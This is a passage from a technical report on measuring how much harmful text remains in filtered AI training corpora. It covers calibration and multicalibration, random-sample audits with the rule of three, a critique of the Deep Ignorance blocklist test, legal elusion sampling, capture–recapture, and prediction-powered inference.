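In the calibration phase, a researcher labels a sample from a base dataset and fits a calibration curve, which gives the chance that an item with a given score is positive. The sample can contain extra items from rare score bands, because selecting items by score does not change the curve. Combining the curve with the scores of the whole dataset gives the prevalence. Filtering also selects items by score, so a developer can apply this phase to a retained corpus by using only the part of the curve below the threshold.

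In the extrapolation phase, the researcher estimates prevalence in a target dataset without new labels, which requires one of two assumptions. The first is that the calibration curve is stable, so an item with a given score is as likely to be positive as before. The second is that the class-conditional densities are stable, so each class keeps its distribution of scores, as histogram matching assumes.

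Wu and Resnick tested the calibration phase on 20,000 simulated items, 20.00% of them positive. They labelled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands. The calibrated estimate was 20.40%, with a 95% interval of 19.86% to 20.91%, whereas averaging the raw scores gave 39.68%. With a weaker classifier, the calibrated estimate was 19.71%, but the interval was almost three times as wide.

They then simulated target datasets in which one property stayed stable and the other changed:

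| What stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.00% | 52.63% | 60.21% |
| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.00% | 23.91% | 60.51% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.72% | 58.16% | 63.11% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.38% | 33.32% | 97.97% |

The right assumption gave a good estimate even with a weak classifier, and a strong classifier limited the error from a wrong assumption. Wrongly assuming a stable curve understates changes, because the estimate can never go above the curve's highest value or below its lowest. Wrongly assuming stable densities exaggerates changes, sometimes so much that the estimate reaches 0% or 100%.

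Wu and Resnick also applied the framework to comments on news stories in 2022. For each of three platforms, paid workers labelled about 1,150 comments from August 2021, with five workers judging each comment. The researchers then used Perspective API scores to estimate the share of comments that were toxic in each week of 2022. Their overall estimates were 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 7.75% for Reddit.

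The choice of assumption mattered much more than sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit if the curve was assumed to be stable, but less toxic if the densities were assumed to be stable.

Perspective API changed in May 2022 and began giving many comments much lower scores. The researchers fitted a new curve using the same labelled comments with their new scores. Estimates based on a stable curve changed little, while those based on stable densities or on raw scores fell sharply. A sudden and lasting drop in toxicity that week is unlikely, so the steadier estimates are some evidence for the stable-curve assumption. The result also means that a developer who updates a filter can keep the old labels if they rescore the documents with the new classifier and recalculate the rates.

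For a new corpus, Wu and Resnick suggest making each estimate with two independent classifiers. If the two classifiers' estimates agree under one assumption but not the other, the first assumption is more plausible. Labelling a second sample from the new corpus would be a more direct test.

### When one calibration curve is not enough

The calibration curve can change between corpora even if each text's chance of being harmful stays the same, as in the earlier example of insulting forum posts and news reports quoting insults. Tasche shows that a curve stays valid under every possible change in the mix of texts only if the score captures everything in the text that bears on the label. Selecting texts by the score itself, as filtering does, doesn't change the curve for the texts that remain, even if the score misses some of this information.

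Using very few bands makes the problem worse. In Tasche's example, 30% of the labelled collection is positive, and the target collection has much higher values of a single feature that predicts the label. With the parameters Tasche gives, the true prevalence in the target is about 76%. Splitting the items at one threshold and applying the labelled collection's positive rate on each side to the target gives at most about 65% for any threshold. The items above the threshold in the target are further above it than those in the labelled collection, so a larger share of them is positive.

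Human labels on the toxic comments are evidence that calibration curves differ between sources. A YouTube comment with a Perspective API score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. A single curve fitted to all three platforms would therefore underestimate toxicity in a corpus with a larger share of YouTube comments than the labeled sample.

Filters also treat text about different groups of people differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified an average of about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples from Common Crawl, then measured what share of the mentions each filter would remove:

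| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

These are removal rates, not error rates, since nobody labelled the sentences. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in content. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the removed mentions of Western women, but it wasn't among their five most common occupations in the original samples.

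But false alarms probably contribute too. The study also tested a list based on HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms, and one of the list's five most frequent matches was "married to", which is common in harmless biographies. If a filter's false alarms are concentrated in biographies of women, a high score for one of these biographies is weaker evidence of harm than the same score elsewhere. A single calibration curve averages over this difference.

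### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. For every group g in a chosen collection and every score p,

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p,\; X \in g) = p$$

where f(X) is the score. The groups can overlap, so a page might count both as a forum thread and as medical text. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) describes multicalibration as a middle ground between calibration on average and calibration for every possible combination of features, which is often impossible.

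In the forum example, multicalibration would replace the shared score of 0.8 with 0.95 for the posts and 0.05 for the reports. If a new corpus has five reports for every post, the new scores average (0.95 + 5 × 0.05)/6, or 20%. This is the true rate, whereas the old score would still give 80%.

To see when this works in general, let w(x) be the number of times more common a text x is in the new corpus than in the labelled one. Under covariate shift, the error from averaging the scores over the new corpus is

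$$\text{bias} = E_{\text{labelled}}\big[\,w(X)\,(f(X)-Y)\,\big]$$

This bias is the average gap between score and label over the labelled corpus, with a larger weight w on texts that are more common in the new corpus. If the groups do not overlap and w depends only on a document's group and score, multicalibration makes the gap average zero among documents with the same w, so the bias is zero. For a filter, w is zero above the threshold and constant below it. Since w then depends only on the score, ordinary calibration on the unfiltered corpus is enough. Multicalibration becomes useful when the developer moves to a new crawl or changes another step of the pipeline.

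Kim, Kern and colleagues connected multicalibration with estimates for new populations in *Universal adaptability*. They compared it with propensity scoring, which reweights the labelled data to resemble one target population. A multicalibrated predictor can be trained without knowing that population in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes later results in which multicalibrated predictors matched reweighting and often did better, both overall and within subgroups.

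In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) applied multicalibration to counting with imperfect classifiers. They proved that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased prevalence estimates under covariate shift, and that standard calibration and quantification methods lack this guarantee. In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed close to zero.

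Linder and colleagues also tested the method on two real tasks, estimating employment in different US states from the American Community Survey and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both, but it still needed calibration data that covered the main ways the states or countries differed. Neither task involves a category nearly as rare as harmful documents in a filtered corpus.

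*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains how to produce multicalibrated scores. The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest average error, weighted by the number of items. It shifts those scores by the size of the error, rounds them to a fixed grid, and repeats until no group's error exceeds a tolerance. Some combinations contain very few labelled items, so the algorithm can fit noise. The researchers reduce this problem by correcting all the scores in a group above or below a given value together, which uses more data for each correction.

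Web text lacks the ready-made groups that survey data has, such as age or state. When estimating whether a language model's answers were correct, Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering texts by meaning and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each text. A developer could similarly ask whether a page is a forum thread, quotes someone else's words or discusses a particular group of people.

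The tolerance, α, has to be very small when harm is rare. In the definition Detommaso and colleagues use, a group's average squared error must stay below α divided by the group's share of the data. If α is 0.0001, scores for the whole corpus could be off by up to one percentage point, which is ten times a prevalence of 0.1%. Scores for a group that makes up 1% of the corpus could be off by up to ten points.

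Multicalibration also cannot correct for a difference between kinds of pages that its groups don't separate. Suppose that pages in an unfamiliar slang make up 1% of the lowest score band, and that 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the other pages. The rate for the band is about 1 in 50,000. If slang pages make up 10% of the band in the next crawl, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,200, even though the rate for each kind of page is unchanged. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the original band would include about 100 slang pages, probably none of them harmful. To detect the difference, the developer would have to suspect that slang matters and deliberately label thousands of slang pages.

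## Auditing the retained corpus by random sampling

In an audit, the developer draws documents at random from the retained corpus, has people label them, and uses the labels to calculate an upper limit on the number of harmful documents in the whole corpus. This avoids the assumptions that the methods described so far use in place of missing labels, such as that recall carries over from a benchmark or that a calibration curve holds in score bands where few documents have labels. The limit is valid however poor the filter's scores are, but getting a low enough limit can require millions of labels.

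### Why labels from the removed pile are not enough

Developers often label flagged documents, because that is where harmful ones are easiest to find. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved in July 2026 that these labels cannot limit the number of harmful documents the filter missed. What they call the "excluded pool" of a search is the retained corpus here. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a procedure uses the text of every document, the filter's decisions and any number of labels from the removed pile. It reports an upper limit on the number of harmful documents retained, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true labels are.
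2. Take any corpus. Imagine a second one with the same documents, filter decisions and removed-pile labels, but in which every retained document is harmful.
3. The procedure receives the same information in both cases, so it reports the same limit. If it involves chance, it reports each possible limit with the same probability.
4. In the second corpus, the limit is correct only if it is at least the size of the whole retained corpus. The procedure must therefore report a limit that high at least 95% of the time.
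5. By step 3, it must do so for the first corpus too.

The only limit such a procedure can guarantee is that no more than all of the retained documents are harmful.

The argument also holds in more realistic cases than one where every retained web page is harmful. Two filtered corpora can have identical removed piles even if one still contains 50,000 harmful documents and the other 300,000. To tell them apart, a developer needs either labels from the retained corpus or an assumption that connects the retained corpus to something already measured, such as recall on a benchmark. Such an assumption may be true, but the theorem shows that labels from the removed pile cannot test it.

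### The exact limit and the rule of three

Suppose the developer labels n documents drawn at random from the retained corpus and finds k harmful ones. If the residual prevalence is ρ, the chance of finding k or fewer is

$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\rho^{i}(1-\rho)^{n-i}$$

This chance falls as ρ rises, and the 95% upper limit is the largest ρ for which the chance is still at least 5%. This limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so it is correct at least 95% of the time for any sample size.

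If the developer finds nothing, the formula reduces to (1 − ρ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the rule of three, if a random sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful fraction of the corpus is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Finding no harmful documents in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of about 1%, and finding none in 300,000 gives about 1 in 100,000.

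| Harmful documents found | Upper limit | Upper limit with 300,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 48,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1 in 29,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1 in 18,000 |

Finding one harmful document raises the limit by more than half, so an audit that must find none to meet its target is likely to succeed only if the corpus is much cleaner than the target. With 300,000 labels and a target of 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none is 74% if the true residual rate is 1 in a million, but only 37% if it is 1 in 300,000. In the billion-document example, where about 1 in 20,000 retained documents is harmful, the developer would expect to find 15 harmful documents.

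The binomial formula assumes independent draws, but an auditor would not label the same document twice. Accounting for this lowers the upper limit slightly. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and an audit of 300 of the other 70,000 finds nothing relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the binomial upper limit is 856 missed sentences, and the exact limit for a finite collection is 853.

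To turn an upper limit on the number of missed documents into a lower limit on recall, the developer also needs to know how many harmful documents the filter caught. In the same example, 100 of a sample of 500 flagged sentences are relevant, which implies that at least 4,983 of all the flagged sentences are. The two limits hold together with 95% confidence, so recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or about 85%, at that confidence level.

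### The fewest labels that could work

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that, without further assumptions, no other audit could save many labels compared with random sampling. Suppose a developer wants to certify that fewer than m of N retained documents are harmful. The audit should pass a corpus with no harmful documents with probability at least 1 − β, and a corpus with m or more with probability at most δ.

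Start with a clean corpus, in which the audit labels T retained documents on average, and hide m harmful documents at random. The chance that the audit reaches any of them is at most mT/N. If it reaches none, every label is the same as in the clean corpus, so the result is the same too. The audit therefore passes the contaminated corpus with probability at least 1 − β − mT/N. This must not exceed δ, so

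$$T \ge (1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N}{m}$$

The result applies to audits that choose each document based on earlier labels, and to audits that also label the entire removed pile. A simple random sample needs at most about 3N/m labels at 95% confidence. If β and δ are both 5%, the theoretical minimum is 0.9N/m, so the sample needs at most about 3.3 times the minimum.

In the proof, harmful documents are placed at random, so the filter's scores don't help find them. If harmful documents tend to score higher than harmless ones, using the scores can reduce the number of labels needed, but the size of the reduction depends on where the harmful documents actually fall in the score range.

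### Changing the filter after an audit

The limit is valid only if the developer finalized the filter before seeing the audit's labels. Suppose 1 in 50,000 retained documents is harmful, and an audit of 300,000 finds six. The developer adds blocklist terms that catch all six and checks the same sample again. With no harmful documents left in the sample, the rule of three would put the residual rate below 1 in 100,000. But if the new terms catch few other harmful documents, the true rate is still nearly twice that limit.

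The retuned filter therefore needs fresh labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow developers to use the old labels to design the next version, but not to certify it. Learning only that a filter failed also counts as having seen the labels, because it can influence the next design.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a similar problem in legal document review. Reviewers often estimate recall from the same sample after each batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target, which tends to make them stop too early. In a simple example where every document is relevant and the target recall is 50%, reviewers using a sample of ten documents stop at an average recall of about 45%.

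A developer who wants to choose between several thresholds can plan to certify them all at once by dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them. With ten thresholds, this raises the number of clean labels needed for each from 3/ρ to 5.3/ρ, but the developer can use one random sample for all ten.

If the target is also fixed in advance, the developer can use the full 5% for each test by starting with the strictest threshold, moving to looser ones until one fails, and choosing the loosest that passed. This works because loosening a filter never reduces the number of harmful documents it leaves. The developer can therefore choose a threshold that misses the target only if the strictest such threshold passes its test by mistake.

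### The blocklist test in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology blocklist on two sets of documents. The harmful examples in the first set were 2,444 scientific papers and 7,338 versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The blocklist's recall was 98.02%. The second set added web pages labelled for the test, 1,027 of them harmful, and recall rose to 98.21%.

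This rise is not evidence that the blocklist works on the web. O'Brien and colleagues took about 75,000 documents that the blocklist had already flagged and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label them. Because the test included only web pages the blocklist had caught, recall on those pages had to be 100%.

They do not give recall for the web pages separately, but our own calculation from their counts shows that the added pages account for the whole rise:

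$$\frac{9{,}782 \times 0.9802 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} = \frac{10{,}615}{10{,}809} = 98.21\%$$

Adding the web pages lowered precision from 58.28% to 44.02%, which implies about 6,635 more false positives. The test set gained 6,637 harmless web pages, so, allowing for rounding, the blocklist flagged all of them too.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to review whatever the blocklist flagged, and flagged web pages are the right examples for training it. But those pages cannot be used to measure how many harmful web pages the blocklist misses.

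O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of the documents they wanted to remove. The test supports this for scientific papers, although the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection. It is weaker evidence for web pages because the terms are mostly technical, such as "phlebovirus" and "in situ hybridisation". A forum post that explained a method in everyday words might not contain the two terms needed to flag it.

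### What an audit of that corpus would cost

The blocklist left about 375 million pretraining documents. The table shows how many randomly chosen documents a developer would have to label, finding none harmful, to support each claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the retained corpus | Harmful documents it allows | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 30,000 |
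| Below 1 in 100,000 | 3,750 | 300,000 |
| Fewer than 250 documents | 249 | 4.5 million |

At one minute per document, labeling 300,000 documents would take 5,000 hours, and labeling 4.5 million would take 75,000. By the lower bound above, any audit that passes a clean corpus 95% of the time would need at least about 1.35 million labels on average to certify that a corpus contains fewer than 250 harmful documents.

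Checking the blocklist's recall on the web would take far fewer labels. Llama classified 11.4% of the flagged web pages as harmful. If those pages were representative and the labels correct, the 34.5 million removed documents included about 3.9 million harmful ones. For recall to be at least 98%, the blocklist could have missed at most about 80,000 harmful documents, or 1 in 4,700 retained documents. A random sample of about 14,000 retained documents, all labeled harmless, would be enough to support a claim of 98% recall.

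Many harmful documents could remain even at high recall, because the definition O'Brien and colleagues used covers a lot of biology. Under a narrower definition, fewer of the removed documents would count as harmful, so showing the same recall would take more labels.

### Choosing which documents to label

A developer can often get a better estimate from the same number of labels by dividing the retained corpus into score bands and sampling some bands more heavily. Each harmful document found is then weighted by the number of documents it represents. If the developer labels 1 in 1,000 documents in a band, each harmful one counts as 1,000. This method, called inverse-probability weighting or Horvitz–Thompson estimation, gives an unbiased estimate if every document has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

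Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Their system selects an item with a probability proportional to

$$w = u^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where u is its number of views and s is a risk score from an existing safety model. The settings ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε gives items with a score of zero some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate is

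$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i u_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i u_i / p_i}$$

where y is 1 for an item that breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, and p is its selection probability. A developer auditing a training corpus could let u be the number of times training uses each document. The result would then be the harmful share of everything the model reads, counted in documents.

The risk scores affect only which items the language model labels, so poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, Dobi and colleagues compare the estimates based on the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error.

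When Pinterest sampled by risk score as well as views, the share of rule-breaking items in its samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when it sampled by views alone. But finding more harmful items does not necessarily make an estimate more precise. The score bands from the previous section, where the filter leaves 81,000 harmful documents, illustrate why. The lowest band has 900 million of the 990 million retained documents, but only 9,000 of the harmful ones.

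The next table compares four ways of allocating 300,000 labels, including Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to larger bands and to bands whose labels vary more. For the last row, we assume typical raw scores of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 in the three bands, and an ε close to zero.

| Sampling plan | Labels in the lowest band | Expected finds | Standard error (documents) | Upper limit if nothing is found |
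|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 273,000 | 25 | 16,300 | 9,900 |
| Neyman allocation | 170,000 | 170 | 9,200 | 15,900 |
| In proportion to the true rate of harm | 33,000 | 450 | 16,300 | 81,000 |
| In proportion to the raw score | 6,800 | 340 | 34,800 | 398,000 |

A random sample needs about three times as many labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Sampling in proportion to the true rate of harm finds 18 times as many harmful documents as random sampling, but has the same standard error. Most of the additional harmful documents come from the highest band, while the lowest band gets too few labels for a precise estimate. When harm is rare, Neyman allocation amounts to sampling in proportion to the square root of the rate of harm, which favours high-risk documents much less than sampling in proportion to the rate itself.

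Sampling by raw score is worse than random sampling here because it draws very few documents from the lowest band. Each labeled document there represents 133,000 documents, so finding one harmful document would add that many to the estimate. About 93% of such audits would find no harmful documents in the band and would estimate a total of about 72,000, with an apparent standard error of only 4,100. If the rate in the lowest band were 1 in 10,000, the true total would be 162,000, but about half of the audits would still report roughly 72,000 with the same small standard error.

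Dobi and colleagues are aware of this problem. They report that a few heavily weighted items can swing an estimate when the true rate is very low, and their dashboards show an effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

For the raw-score plan in the table, this is about 8,200, even though the developer collects 300,000 labels. Adding 0.05 to every score before sampling would give the lowest band about half of the labels, close to its share under Neyman allocation.

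Neyman allocation can go wrong because the developer has to guess each band's rate in advance. If a pilot sample of 10,000 documents from the lowest band contains nothing harmful, the band's estimated rate and standard deviation are both zero. The formula would then assign no further labels to that band, even though it holds 91% of the retained corpus. It is safer to use the pilot's upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which would give the band about 88% of the labels.

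The table's last column shows that uneven sampling also weakens the guarantee when the developer finds no harmful documents. All the missed documents could be in the band with the fewest labels per document, so the upper limit is about three times the number of documents each label there represents. Random sampling spreads the labels evenly and gives the lowest limit. A developer who expects to find harmful documents and wants an estimate should moderately favour high scores, while one who expects to find none and wants a guarantee should sample evenly.

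In simulations of content moderation, Leipus (2026), *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, found that targeted sampling can greatly reduce variance but may add bias when a classifier's error rates or thresholds do not suit the actual prevalence. A corpus audit that labels no documents below a score cutoff is an extreme case, because those documents have no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for their omission.

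### Elusion in legal document review

Lawyers have long used sampling to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. A party to a lawsuit may have to search millions of files, and software ranks or selects the ones that people will read. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents among those left unread "elusion", which is the same ratio as residual prevalence. Courts can penalise parties for missing their stated search targets, and Lewis and colleagues cite a case over airline prices as an example.

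Sample size has caused confusion in this field. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, explain that a random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That number was then reused for samples that aren't random. Under one rule, reviewers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found, even though software chose those documents.

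A margin of two percentage points is far too wide for a web corpus. In the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, two percent is about 7.5 million documents. If a random sample of 2,399 documents contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful share is about 1 in 800. That limit is tighter, but it still allows for about 470,000 harmful documents in the same corpus.

Estimating recall takes even more labels, because only the harmful documents in the sample contribute to the estimate. Yang and colleagues calculate that a margin of five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a random sample needs about 38,500 documents to contain that many. At 0.1%, it would need 385,000.

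Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, accuse vendors of hiding the difference between a margin of error for the whole collection and one for recall. A vendor might advertise a margin of "±5%", which just means a random sample of 385 documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that sample contains about four relevant documents, far too few to estimate recall to within five points. Grossman and Cormack argue that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. They would rather rely on methods that have done well in controlled studies than on a recall estimate from each case.

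Yang and colleagues are more favourable to sampling and recommend it when a statistical guarantee is necessary, but they agree that it is too expensive for many reviews. But there is good reason to audit a training corpus even if the filter did well in earlier studies, because the filter's measured recall may apply only to documents unlike most of the web, as the *Deep Ignorance* test shows.

Grossman and Cormack also warn against measuring only one stage of a search. If keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers recognise 75% of what remains, overall recall is only 42%. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter has the same structure, because it removes a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flag it. If the blocklist caught 98% of harmful web pages and the classifier then caught 90% of those, the combined recall would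 be about 88%. An audit of the final retained corpus measures the effect of all stages together. Labellers should not know which documents passed the filter, since this could influence their judgement.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. A developer could treat two filters as the two catches. If the harmful documents that the second filter catches are a representative sample of all harmful documents, the share of them that the first filter also caught estimates the first filter's recall. The developer has to label only the flagged documents, to exclude false alarms.

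Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, apply the idea to literature searches with five classifiers instead of two filters. Each classifier proposes documents for review independently, and the researchers count how many classifiers found each relevant document. If f₁ documents turned up once and f₂ turned up twice, Chao's estimate of the number nobody has found is

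$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

When many documents have been found only once, many others have probably not been found at all. In one test, a collection of 2,481 documents contained 120 relevant ones. After 500 review decisions, the classifiers had found 92 of these, including 40 found once and 33 found twice. The formula estimates that 24 were missing, for a total of 116 (95% interval 103 to 145).

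Capture–recapture seems to get around the proof that labels from flagged documents cannot bound the number missed. It does this by assuming that the searches are independent. Bron and colleagues partly control this by running the classifiers separately, so one classifier finding a document does not change another's chance of finding it. But some documents may still be hard for every classifier to find. Chao's method allows for differences in how hard documents are to find, although its estimate is only a lower bound on the total.

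Two filters for harmful text are likely to share blind spots. In the previous section's example, a second classifier with the filter's blind spots led to an estimate of 18,750 missed documents instead of the true 50,000. If the second classifier catches 80% of the 950,000 harmful documents that the filter caught, capture–recapture gives the same wrong estimate and puts the filter's recall at 98% instead of 95%.

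A high lower bound is still a useful warning that the filter has probably missed a lot. But a developer who wants to claim that a corpus is clean needs an upper bound. If none of the filters can process a particular language, for example, they would never find the harmful documents written in it, and the estimate would be the same however many the corpus contained.

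## Errors in the audit's own labels

The audit limits in the previous section assume that every label is correct. People and language models both mislabel documents, and when harmful documents are very rare, even a careful labeller's mistakes can outnumber them.

### False alarms set a floor

Suppose 1 in 100,000 documents in a retained corpus is harmful, and a labeller catches every harmful document but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In an audit of 300,000 documents, the labeller would report about 3 real finds and 300 false ones. The measured rate would be about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate, and it would be almost the same if the corpus contained nothing harmful. The exact upper limit from 303 finds is about 1 in 900. Labelling more documents would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

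Dobi and colleagues face the same problem at Pinterest, so they tune their labelling model's prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

That correction is impractical in the example above, where false positives make up 99% of the measured rate. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error equal to the true prevalence would require about ten million documents already known to be harmless.

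Having a more expert reviewer check only the 303 flagged documents takes far less work. If the reviewer rejects 99% of the false alarms, about 3 real finds and 3 false ones remain. But as with a two-stage filter, the second check can only lower recall, because the reviewer may reject real finds and never sees the documents that the first labeller missed.

### Missed documents weaken the guarantee

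Labellers who miss harmful documents make a corpus look cleaner than it is. If 1 in 100,000 documents is harmful, a perfect labeller has about a 5% chance of finding none in a random sample of 300,000. A labeller who misses half the harmful documents has a 22% chance.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their audit to cover this case. Their extension needs a minimum recall s for the labellers, meaning that a labeller has at least a probability s of flagging any given harmful document. If the residual prevalence is ρ, labellers flag at least a share sρ of the retained corpus. The exact audit bound gives an upper limit U on the share they would flag, so

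$$\rho \le \frac{U}{s}$$

With 300,000 labels and no harmful documents found, the limit is about 1 in 80,000 if the labellers' recall, s, is 80%, and 1 in 50,000 if it is 50%. Labellers with 50% recall need twice as many clean labels as labellers with perfect recall to support the same claim. The developer doesn't need to know the labellers' false positive rate, because false positives can only raise U, which makes the limit more cautious.

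An average recall from another test may not be a valid value for s. Labellers might catch 90% of obviously harmful documents but almost none written in coded slang, and the harmful documents left in the retained corpus are the ones the filter missed. Recall must also be measured in the same unit as the count. Zhang and colleagues found that their automated judge caught about one in five patterns of defect, but they warn that correcting the share of faulty conversation turns requires recall measured per turn.

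The extension also doesn't carry over to claims about the filter's recall, which depends on how many harmful documents the filter caught. Labellers inflate that number when they mark harmless documents in the removed pile as harmful. In the earlier example of a search with a certified recall of at least 85%, labellers judged 100 of 500 flagged sentences relevant. If half of those 100 judgements were wrong, the correct figure would be about 73%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say that a recall claim therefore needs either a further assumption, such as a limit on the labellers' false positive rate, or labels that reviewers have checked.

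### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model can label millions of documents cheaply, and people can label a few thousand more accurately. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. Write y for a document's human label and f for its machine label, with 1 meaning harmful and 0 harmless. Over any collection,

$$\text{average of } y = \text{average of } f + \text{average of } (y-f)$$

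The first term on the right is the share that the machine flags, which a very large sample measures precisely. The second is the machine's average error with its sign reversed, which a small human-labelled sample can estimate. With N machine-labelled documents and n documents that have both labels, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar f_N + (\bar y_n - \bar f_n)$$

where a bar means an average over the sample shown.

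PPI needs no recall or false positive rate from a benchmark. If the developer draws the human sample at random from the retained corpus, the machine's average error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error in the corpus, whatever kinds of document cause the errors. The machine can therefore be far less accurate on this corpus than on any earlier one without biasing the result. But PPI treats the human labels as correct, so their errors carry over into the final estimate, and their false alarms still set a floor under it.

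PPI can also be less precise than human labels alone, because a poor machine adds noise. PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the machine labels a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. When N is very large, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\right]$$

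which is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). At that value, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the human labels alone, where r is the correlation between human and machine labels.

For example, suppose a language model flags 5% of a million retained documents, and people label a random 1,000 of them:

| | Machine flags it | Machine does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label harmful | 24 | 6 | 30 |
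| Human label harmless | 36 | 934 | 970 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The machine flags 6% of this sample and people flag 3%, so PPI subtracts 3 points from the machine's overall rate of 5%. For PPI++, the covariance is 0.024 − 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0222 and the variance of the machine labels is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, which gives a λ of 0.39.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.0% | 0.54 points |
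| PPI | 2.0% | 0.64 points |
| PPI++ | 2.6% | 0.45 points |

PPI does worse here than the human labels alone because the machine labels include many false positives. PPI++ gives about the same precision as 1,430 human labels would.

The developer has to estimate λ from the same scarce human labels, so PPI++ can do worse than using those labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that PPI++ does better only if the correlation between human and machine labels is high enough for the sample size. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels, which is 0.1 for 102 labels. Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also introduces bias and can make the intervals too narrow. The developer can remove the bias by choosing λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping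 the halves and averaging the results, but this raises the required correlation to about 0.14 in this example.

### Comparisons with the Rogan–Gladen estimator

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using simulated collections of 2,000 items. They varied the prevalence from 10% to 90%, the machine's recall and specificity from 60% to 80%, and the number of human labels from about 20 to 200. They ran each combination 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

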